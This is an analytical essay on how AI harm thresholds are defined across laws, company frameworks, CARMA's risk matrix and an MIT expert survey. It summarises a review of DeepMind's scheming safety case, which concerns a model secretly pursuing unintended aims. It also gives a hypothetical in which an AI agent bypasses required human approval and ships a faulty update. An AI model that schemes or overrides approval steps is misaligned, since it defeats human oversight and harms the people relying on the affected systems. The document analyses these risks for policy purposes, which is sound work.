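Legislators had a practical reason to include the words. Without them, a company would have to add up every small harm connected with a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and almost any popular model would eventually cross the threshold. But the words also exclude harm that builds up over time, such as a gradual loss of control. If AI systems slowly took over decisions that people could no longer take back, there might never be a single incident to measure.

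"Property" can be intangible, so destroyed data and stolen trade secrets probably count. The statutes don't settle whether lost sales do. A shop that closes for two days loses sales, but it still owns everything it owned before. The draft's phrase about "rights in money" might have made it easier to argue that those sales are property.

In a hypothetical example, a software company lets an AI agent built on a frontier model send updates to its customers. The agent bypasses the required human approval and sends out a faulty update, and computers in shops, airports and offices stop working for two days. Nobody is hurt. The computers' owners spend $400 million replacing machines and restoring data, and businesses lose $6 billion in sales.

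| Definition | Loss that counts | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, if lost sales are not property | $0.4 billion | no |
| State laws, if lost sales are property | $6.4 billion | yes |
| More than $1 billion in economic losses of any kind | $6.4 billion | yes |
| OpenAI | $6.4 billion | no |

xAI's line excludes the outage whatever it costs, because the agent was not a weapon of mass destruction and no terrorist was involved.

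An event that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm also may not count as catastrophic in California, even though OpenAI's figures are much higher. If the outage lasted for months and cost $250 billion in lost sales, but the damage to machines and data stayed at $900 million, OpenAI's definition would cover it and a narrow reading of the state laws would not. An analyst therefore can't convert one label into the other by comparing the numbers alone.

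Some company rules also exclude harm that would have happened anyway. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's commitment to stop development applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, even though the attack would kill just as many people. The rule is therefore about blame more than impact. California's exclusion for publicly accessible information has a similar purpose but is narrower, because it covers only information available from a source other than an AI model.

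### A safety case without a definition

The lack of a number can undermine an argument that depends on one. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind's researchers argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. They used tests to argue that the model didn't have both.

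*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, found no definition of "severe harm" in the case. A separate DeepMind paper described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the threshold open. It placed a self-driving car crash below the threshold and an existential catastrophe above it, and said society should judge everything in between.

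DeepMind's position has some merit, since a company has no special authority to decide how many deaths are tolerable. The reviewers answered that society has reached no agreement, so the company must at least state what scale of harm its argument covers. Readers need a stated figure before they can disagree with it and redo the argument with another one.

The review's definition of severe harm draws on the RAISE Act and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, on which severe harm means 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in losses. The review's appendix sets the threshold at more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, all from a single incident. The main text instead gives the deaths as "100–1000", which, read literally, would exclude an event that killed 5,000 people. This mistake is easy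 to make when turning one level of a scale into a threshold, because the level's upper limit has to be removed.

The definition decided one of the main disputes. DeepMind's researchers had assumed that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

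The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample if the threshold for severe harm is $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that, so it wasn't severe by the reviewers' own definition. Under OpenAI's threshold, neither event would count as severe, so neither would contradict DeepMind's assumption. DeepMind gives no threshold, so it's impossible to tell whether the reviewers refuted the assumption or were talking about smaller disasters than DeepMind had in mind.

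The reviewers also needed the definition to judge how strong the evidence should be, since engineers require much more proof for a system that could kill people than for one that could only annoy them. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had meant it as exploratory research. The missing number is a more serious fault if a release depended on the safety case.

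### Grading the companies' risk tolerance

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company needs a probability as well as a harm threshold. Stelling and colleagues call the combination a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. An example with invented figures is "We will not release a model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack killing 1,000 people." OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes the number of people harmed but not a probability.

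The assessment scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Scores on risk tolerance were lower. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

Companies scored much better where a description in words was enough. Meta earned 75% for its list of outcomes, xAI got 50% for its threshold, and only four of the twelve companies scored below 25%, including DeepMind with 10%. No company scored above 10% for expressing its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and 10% is the grade for barely acknowledging a subject. No company documented how it arrived at its tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it.

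The grades deserve some caution. OpenAI and Meta both received 10% for quantified tolerance, OpenAI because it had published figures for severe harm and Meta because it hoped that sharing its approach would encourage better quantification. A criterion that gives both the same score is too coarse to rank companies. Stelling and colleagues also describe their criteria as aspirational and their scoring as partly subjective, and they disclose that SaferAI helped the company G42 write its framework. These problems don't affect the finding that nobody had published a probability, which readers can check against the frameworks.

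A company might reasonably reply that it can't honestly calculate such a probability. A stated tolerance would depend on a chance that nobody can measure, as the hospital worm's expected impact did. Stating one would still be useful, because outsiders could then see if the company relaxed it. In practice, the companies decide by capability, such as whether a model can give "meaningful uplift" to somebody building a weapon. Most of them don't specify how much uplift is meaningful, so the uncertainty remains but is harder to see.

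### Why a simple line can be enforced

The best argument for a single threshold is that a court can apply it. If the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, investigators can count the casualties after an attack and determine whether it was crossed, without agreeing on how to combine different kinds of harm. Nobody could do this with the British register's published scores. A single threshold also prevents a company from offsetting a catastrophic harm by averaging it with low scores for other harms.

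The threshold is also low enough to work with inaccurate estimates. Assessors may disagree by a factor of a hundred about how many people an engineered pandemic would kill, but answers from 100,000 to 10 million are all far above 50. Precision matters only for events near the threshold, such as the two-day outage. With a much higher threshold, like OpenAI's, it would matter for more of the serious threats.

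Enforcement is weaker before a disaster, when it would do the most good. None of the three laws forbids a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. They require large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about the risk. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine in California at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework and add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In Illinois the limit was $3 million when the bill passed, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and only the attorney general can seek the fine. These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single California fine is at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

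A regulator who wanted to challenge a company's assessment in advance would have to show that a harm was "foreseeable and material", and the 50-person threshold doesn't help with that. Independent auditors may help in Illinois from 2028, since they will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. However, a company that wrote vague thresholds into its framework will pass the audit more easily.

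## A six-level harm scale from probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations and spacecraft use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. In April 2025 the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a US nonprofit project, published a version for AI systems. Assessors give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8, then look up a risk level from 0 to 9 in a table. The top severity level starts at 500 million deaths, while the top level in the British register starts just above 1,000.

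### From power stations to AI systems

A traditional assessment often starts by assuming an initiating event, such as the failure of a pump. An engineer then draws an event tree, which branches wherever something else could go right or wrong. The engineer can also work backwards from the accident, using a fault tree to find its possible causes. Suppose a cooling pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, the backup fails to start 1 time in 50, and the operators fail to react 1 time in 20. The chance of all three in a given year is 1 in 100,000, but only if each figure already assumes the failures before it. If one flood would disable both pumps, the backup will fail far more often than 1 time in 50 when the operators need it.

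Engineers can take such figures from records of pump failures. Nobody has comparable records for advanced AI, and CARMA accepts that past failures may not predict future ones. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, an overview on the project's website, suggests initiating events for AI, such as a jailbreak, in which a hostile user gets round a model's safeguards, or a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

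To find hazards, assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and networks, and the things it could damage. For each item, they hold the rest fixed and ask what would become possible if that item reached the highest level plausible for the system. They look for harm from both competence, such as a well-planned cyberattack, and incompetence, such as bad decisions in running a nuclear plant.

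The assessor then describes the pathway to harm as a chain of steps and estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Under the non-containment assumption, British officials assume that certain defences have failed and score what follows, but CARMA's assessors can treat each defence as a step with its own chance of failing. They also record which safeguards they have assumed.

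The likelihood level applies to an outcome of a particular severity within a stated period, such as one year or five. This avoids the ambiguity in the British pandemic entry, where the likelihood score may cover any pandemic or only the severe one in the scenario. A threat with several possible outcomes can have a separate pair of severity and likelihood levels for each.

### Thresholds from Fibonacci numbers

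In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, and so on. CARMA sets the upper limit of severity level 1 at the eighth number, 21, then multiplies each limit by the next number in the sequence to get the upper limit of the next level. The upper limit of level n is therefore F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), where F(k) is the k-th Fibonacci number. Each level after the first starts at the rounded upper limit of the level before it.

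| Severity level | Starts at (deaths) | Upper limit from the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 21 | a bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | 21 × 34 = 714 | a plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | 714 × 55 = 39,270 | the 9/11 attacks |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030 | the Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320 | the Second World War |
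| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | none needed | a third world war |

For level 6 the formula would give 117 billion, about fourteen times the number of people alive.

CARMA justifies the growing steps by arguing that the effects of AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a threat to civilization. This is a weak argument for the spacing, because if cascades make huge disasters more common, the assessor should raise their likelihood level and can leave the severity thresholds unchanged. Nor do Fibonacci numbers in particular have any connection to how harms cascade, such as when a power cut leads to a food shortage. CARMA also says it chose the starting number and the number of levels to get practical thresholds, which is a more convincing explanation.

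The steps between CARMA's thresholds grow, so the scale makes finer distinctions among small disasters than among large ones. A pandemic that kills 4 million people and one that kills 400 million both score 5. A scale meant to include the worst AI threats seems to need its finer distinctions among large disasters instead. With equal steps, each threshold between 1 death and 500 million would be about 55 times the one below, and levels 2 to 5 would start at 55, 3,000, 166,000 and 9 million deaths.

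Estimates of the largest disasters are the least certain, and wide levels at the top of the scale can help experts agree on a score despite that uncertainty. If their estimates for a pandemic range from 4 million to 400 million deaths, they can all agree on level 5. But if the estimates range from 1 million to 100 million, which is the same factor, the experts will be split between levels 4 and 5.

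The scale separates many events that the British register scores the same. An attack that kills 1,500 people scores 3 and a pandemic that kills 840,000 scores 4, whereas both get the register's top score for deaths. The scale still has a ceiling, since a war that kills more than 500 million people and human extinction both score 6.

### Deaths, dollars and lost jobs

CARMA translated the death thresholds into equivalent amounts of other harms. In most rows, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage, a little below the US health department's central value of a statistical life. One death also corresponds to about 300 people out of work for a year or more, which implies roughly $33,000 per person. Applying both rates at every level shows where the published figures depart from them:

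| Level | Damage at $10 million per death | Damage as published | Out of work at 300 per death | Out of work as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | $200 million | $200 million | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | $7 billion | $7 billion | 210,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | $400 billion | $40 billion | 12 million | 12 million |
| 5 | $35 trillion | $35 trillion | about 1 billion | 15,000 |
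| 6 | $5,000 trillion | $400 trillion | 150 billion | "Most humans cannot make enough to live" |

Two versions of CARMA's table contain the same unusual figures, so the figures didn't come from an error in a single copy. The $40 billion at level 4 is probably missing a zero. CARMA lists Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion in damage, as an example of level 3. That fits if level 4 starts at $400 billion rather than $40 billion.

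The months-long computer outage in the previous section, which cost $250 billion, scores 4 with the published threshold but 3 with the calculated one.

The $400 trillion threshold at level 6 may be deliberately low. It implies only $800,000 per death, and CARMA doesn't explain why. At $10 million per death, the threshold would be roughly forty times the world's annual output, more than any economic collapse could destroy. The figure of 15,000 unemployed at level 5 is harder to defend because it is lower than the figure for level 3. An event that puts 15,000 people out of work would therefore qualify as both "tragic" and "extreme".

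PRA for AI also includes the severity definitions in its workbook, the spreadsheet where assessors record their scores. Anyone scoring a threat by dollars or jobs should check these rows against the workbook's figures before relying on them. The death thresholds follow the formula throughout.

### From a pathway to a risk level

Each likelihood level from 8 down to 1 covers a factor of ten. Level 8 means a chance of at least 1 in 10, and level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for chances below 1 in a trillion and always gives a risk level of zero. A chance of 1 in a billion therefore has no level. CARMA combines likelihood and severity in this table:

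| Likelihood level (lowest chance) | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 (1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 (1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 (1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
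| 2 (1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 (1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The hospital worm shows how the table works. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI model can write such a worm within five years. If a model can, there is a 25% chance that somebody uses the worm against hospitals in that time. If somebody does, there is a 10% chance that it gets into the hospitals' networks. These invented figures multiply to 2%. The next step is to multiply the 2% by the chance of each outcome from the first section. The outcomes with 1,000 and 10,000 deaths are both at severity level 3, so their chances are added together.

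| Outcome | Chance within five years | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 1.4% | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 or 10,000 deaths | 0.6% | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 million deaths | 0.002% | 4 | 5 | 6 |

CARMA reports the highest risk level, so the worm gets a 6, which comes from its least likely outcome. In the first section, cutting the chance of that outcome to a tenth reduced the worm's expected impact to about a sixth. Here the same change lowers the risk level only from 6 to 5. The coarse levels make the score less sensitive to a probability that nobody can measure. They also hide differences between threats. With the same 2% chance of success, the dam attack also gets a 6, although its expected death toll is little more than half the worm's.

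CARMA also takes the maximum when assessors make independent estimates, compare their reasoning and still disagree. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it makes the result depend on the size of the team. If every assessor makes random errors, the highest of ten estimates will usually be further above the true value than the highest of three. Two teams could therefore give the same system different risk levels only because one team is larger.

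### How much risk one level covers

For risk level 6, the lowest and highest expected deaths in each cell of the table are:

| Chance | Deaths if it happens | Lowest expected deaths | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 700 to 40,000 | 7 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 40,000 to 3.5 million | 40 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 million to 500 million | 350 | 500,000 |
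| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million to 500 million | 35 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 500 million to 8 billion | 50 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 500 million to 8 billion | 5 | 800 |

Two risks at level 6 can thus differ by a factor of 100,000. The ranges of neighbouring levels also overlap, so a risk with a lower expected toll can get a higher level. A 1 in 120,000 chance of 480 million deaths has an expected toll of 4,000 and gets a 5, while a 1 in 80 million chance of 560 million deaths has an expected toll of 7 and gets a 6.

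The table is still reliable for large differences. If two scenarios are at least four risk levels apart, the one with the higher level always has more expected deaths. A gap of three levels doesn't guarantee this. A 1 in 8 chance of 800 deaths and a 1 in 20,000 chance of 2 million deaths both amount to 100 expected deaths, but the first has a risk level of 7 and the second a 4. An assessor who worries most about catastrophes would probably want the second to score higher.

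### Cox's criticism and the replies

Cox described these faults in 2008. He found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

Ranking errors are worst when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. A matrix can then do worse than a random ranking, according to a post about Cox's argument on the blog Eight to Late (2009). For example, a two-by-two matrix might set the threshold for "high" at a 50% chance and 50 deaths. It would give the lowest rating to an event with a 40% chance of killing 40 people, which is low on both counts, and the middle rating to an event with a 60% chance of killing five people, which is high on probability. The first event has an expected toll of 16 deaths and the second only 3, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order.

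The worse outcomes of an AI threat are often less likely, as they are for the worm. CARMA's table has many more cells than a two-by-two matrix, which helps in ranking such outcomes. The worm's three outcomes scored 5, 5 and 6, and their expected tolls are about 1, 15 and 200 deaths, so the first two tied but none were ranked in the wrong order.

Cox also worked out some minimum conditions for a usable matrix, summarized in Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009). Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, and a small change in likelihood or impact should not move a risk from one extreme to the other. As far as possible, equal risks should get the same rating. CARMA's table easily meets the first condition for expected deaths, since the smallest expected toll at level 9 is 350,000 and the largest at level 0 is less than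 one hundredth of a death. It also meets the second, because no level 9 cell touches a level 0 cell. It does much worse at giving equal risks the same rating, as the two scenarios with 100 expected deaths show.

Cox also objects that risk levels can mislead decisions about spending. Suppose a vaccine programme cuts the chance of a pandemic with 400 million deaths from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 9,000. The expected number of deaths falls from about 364,000 to 44,000, but both chances are within likelihood level 5, so the risk level stays at 6. A government that looked only at the change in risk level would conclude that the programme had achieved nothing.

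Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, says many readers have misread Cox's paper as a condemnation of risk matrices. Cox concluded that people should use them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", and Talbot agrees. His main complaint is that Cox tested poorly designed matrices. He argues that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix and that a register of several hundred risks usually reduces to 30 to 50, so poor resolution matters less than it seems.

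The point about design is fair, and CARMA's table supports it, but any table with wide cells can still reverse the order of two risks near the edges of those cells. A shorter register still needs to be in the right order. Talbot's stronger argument is that matrices keep a workshop on track and start discussions that can be more useful than the ratings. A group could get much of this benefit by discussing ranges of deaths and probabilities without turning them into a risk level.

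Krisper would replace levels with probability distributions, and describes a tool in development, RISKEE, that calculates with actual quantities. It does this on an attack tree, a diagram of the routes an attacker could take to a goal.

### The case for coarse bands

CARMA defends wide levels on the grounds that exact probabilities would imply knowledge nobody has. No assessor can show that an unprecedented event has a 1 in 40,000 chance rather than 1 in 60,000, and both fall within likelihood level 4. Wide levels also save time, which assessors can use to examine more hazards. CARMA deliberately gives up depth for breadth because it considers a mediocre answer to the right question often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

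It also requires assessors to record their evidence and assumptions and how much the result depends on them. This largely meets Cox's demand for careful explanations. A reader who disagrees with the 10% chance that the worm gets into hospital networks can find that figure, change it, and look up a new risk level.

But bands don't make the probabilities easier to judge. CARMA concedes that people are bad at telling very low probabilities apart and that different teams may not reproduce each other's results. An assessor who can't tell 1 in 200,000 from 1 in 20 million still has to pick between likelihood levels 3 and 1. Recording a range would avoid that choice. Experts from high-risk industries who reviewed the method suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they start. This would address the difficulty of judging low probabilities more directly than wider bands do.

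CARMA argues that precision matters less for the worst outcomes, because even a tiny chance of a global catastrophe implies a large expected loss. The risk table partly reflects this view, since at severity level 6, a drop in the chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million lowers the risk level only from 9 to 6. Assessors can therefore disagree widely about the likelihood of human extinction and still give it similar scores.

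The drawback is a milder form of the ceiling problem. Any threat that an assessor can link to 500 million deaths gets at least a 6, the same score as the hospital worm, if its probability is at least 1 in 100 million. In a one-year assessment, CARMA's table would give a 6 or more to such scenarios even when they are a thousand times less likely than the usual British cutoff of 1 in 100,000.

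## The MIT expert survey: one scale across ten kinds of harm

CARMA designed its scale for a team studying one AI system in detail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland wanted to compare AI risks of every kind. They asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 risks could do by 2030, using a single scale covering ten kinds of harm, from deaths to lost privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the average answers. The highest was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm within five years. On this scale, more than a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion is catastrophic.

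### Three rounds of questions

The survey followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's reasoning without seeing names. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts saw how the others had answered, read their unsigned comments and could change their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group. The comments can also reveal that two people disagree only because they read a definition differently. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

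The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five severity levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who assigned 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points, in that order, estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe. The researchers averaged these answers across the panel. They also calculated a mean severity, which for this expert would be 3.45 out of 5. The mean treats the levels as evenly spaced, and risks with the same mean can differ in their chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race between AI developers or states) both have a mean severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5%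 and 16.6%.

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Neither scenario includes a non-containment assumption, so an expert who trusted today's defences would put fewer points on the top level. The answers therefore combine the likelihood of a harm with its size. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared a spending figure would steer the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies as a result.

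### What the experts answered

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity, with the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
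| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the average varies. An interval therefore shows how much the result depends on who was on the panel, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth. The first two intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the survey which of those risks is greater. The interval for false information extends below 10%. When a group is small, a few people can also change its average. If two of the 34 raters of environmental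 harm had each cut their estimate by 35 points, the average with mitigations would have dropped from 12% to about 10%.

The 18 risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that a bioweapon made with AI help plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mainly causes of other harms. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe deployment and arms races. A single engineered pandemic could therefore add to the scores of all four of these risks. The researchers warn readers not to combine the percentages, since the panel never estimated the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

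### Where the scale came from

The rubric describes each level for ten kinds of harm. These are the top three levels for four of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | systematic voter suppression | breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | breach affecting more than 1 million, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
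| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The other six are damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of human and civil rights.

Most of these categories go back to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) divided harms into tangible ones, such as injuries and financial losses, and intangible ones, such as lost privacy. An observer can verify a broken arm, but reasonable people often disagree about whether an intangible harm has occurred. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a future version, so the survey's severity levels do not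 come from their framework.

Simon Mylius, an AI governance researcher, supplied the levels. He had built a tool that uses a language model to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) gave each category its own scale and wrote, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". His spot-checks suggested that the tool's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about a fifth of incidents, more often in categories that rely on description than in those that use numbers.

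The survey relied on the equivalence that Mylius had declined to assert. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran it, experts who thought a risk could cause several types of harm had to use the highest severity level among them. That rule works only if the top levels are about equally bad. Otherwise the column with the easiest threshold decides the score. (Mylius is one of the survey's 188 listed authors, so he presumably knew about the new use.)

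The survey also changed what the scale measures, from the harm of one incident to the harm from a whole category of risk over five years. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses an expanded version of the scale with 13 kinds of harm, rates incidents one at a time and so leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A threshold that is hard to reach in one incident can be easy to reach worldwide over five years. One death is enough for level 3, for example, and one panellist gave no points to "minor" harm from competitive dynamics because a teenager had already died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

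### The price of a death at each level

Dividing the lowest financial loss at each level by the lowest number of deaths gives the exchange rate that the rubric implies:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million per death |
| 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million per death |
| 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 per death |

The rate drops because the death thresholds rise faster than the financial ones. Level 4 runs from 100 deaths to a million, a factor of 10,000, while its financial range covers a factor of only 100. Level 5 would have had to start at $1 trillion to keep the rate at $1 million per death.

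Even $1 million is well below the value of a statistical life that American agencies use. At a round $10 million per death, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the physical threshold, and a million deaths equal $10 trillion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm errs in the opposite direction, with a rate of roughly $100 million per casualty, a thousand times the survey's.

If the hospital worm from the first section kills 10,000 patients, it scores 4. The months-long computer outage from the section on legal thresholds, which costs $250 billion and hurts nobody, scores 5. At $10 million per death, the worm's deaths alone amount to $100 billion of harm, so the outage is about two and a half times as bad. But the rubric gives the outage the same score as more than a million deaths, which would be at least forty times as bad as the outage.

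The financial threshold seems too low even if the columns weren't meant to be equivalent and each only marks the point where its kind of harm becomes catastrophic by its own standard. The rubric describes level 5 as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", but Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion in damage without causing an economic collapse.

### Reaching the top through money alone

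The experts' written comments show that some of them did reach level 5 by counting money. Saeri and colleagues published a selection, in which panellists described these routes:

| Risk | Financial route to "catastrophic" |
|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | attacks that involve AI already cost more than $20 billion a year |
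| False information | scams and trade disputes could cost more than $100 billion over five years |
| Discrimination | biased decisions on jobs, insurance and loans could cost $20 billion a year |
| Inequality and unemployment | a million software engineers could each lose a year's pay of $100,000 |

The $20 billion a year figure is the $100 billion threshold spread over five years. It appears in several anonymous comments, some of which may be by the same person. Counted this way, steady losses can make a risk catastrophic without any disaster. The comments give no sources for their totals, so they show how panellists reasoned but are weak evidence of what AI crime costs.

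The panellist who gave the engineers example called the question "severely flawed". A million people could lose a year's pay in a future that is good for society overall, but the rubric counts only the loss. At CARMA's rate, a million lost jobs would correspond to about 3,300 deaths and score 3 out of 6.

Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm it adds. For example, some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The number of deaths attributed to such a formula depends on whether it is compared with a perfect test or with an expensive one that those patients couldn't get. Hoffmann and Frase had dealt with part of this problem by counting harm only if it would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour. Under that rule, the harm from a cyberattack that used AI doesn't count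 if the criminals would have carried out the attack anyway.

Measuring harm in money causes the most trouble in the category of weapons and cyberattacks, which ranges from ordinary malware to engineered pathogens. An expert who expects $100 billion in losses from cybercrime and one who expects a pandemic with 50 million deaths would both put their points on level 5, and the panel's 21% doesn't show how much comes from each kind of forecast.

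### A missing $90 billion

The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion. The column for property damage has the same gap. One panellist asked which category to choose for losses in between.

The gap comes from a late correction. In the first version, level 5 began at $10 billion, which would have valued a death at $10,000. When six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud, the researchers learned that some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 unchanged. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring. Extending level 4 to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

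The effect on the results is impossible to work out. Experts who rounded a $50 billion loss up made catastrophe look more likely, while rounding down made it look less likely. Losses in the gap are also plausible. For example, fraud that costs $10 billion a year for five years totals $50 billion.

### Dictatorship and dollars

The political anchors are harder to test because a democracy has no accepted dollar value. But the lower levels of the rubric pair some political and financial harms strangely. Level 2, "minor", includes both election interference with widespread misinformation campaigns and a loss of $10,000. Level 4 includes both an authoritarian takeover and a loss of $100 million, which many companies could survive.

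The columns are also inconsistent with each other. If one country's institutions collapse and a dictator takes over, that scores a 4 in the democracy column, the same level as 100 deaths. If the dictator then sets up total surveillance, that scores a 5 in the privacy column, the same level as a million deaths, because the column doesn't require the surveillance state to be global.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody can remove, may belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Level 5, the top of the scale, understates how bad lock-in would be, which is the reverse of the error in the financial column. It also understates human extinction, which shares the level with a $100 billion loss. The scale therefore can't separate the worst harms from much smaller ones, and its ceiling for financial losses is much lower than CARMA's.

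### Reading the headline

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". The article gave the full definition further down, including the $100 billion and the intangible harms, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have taken 21.5% as the chance of mass death.

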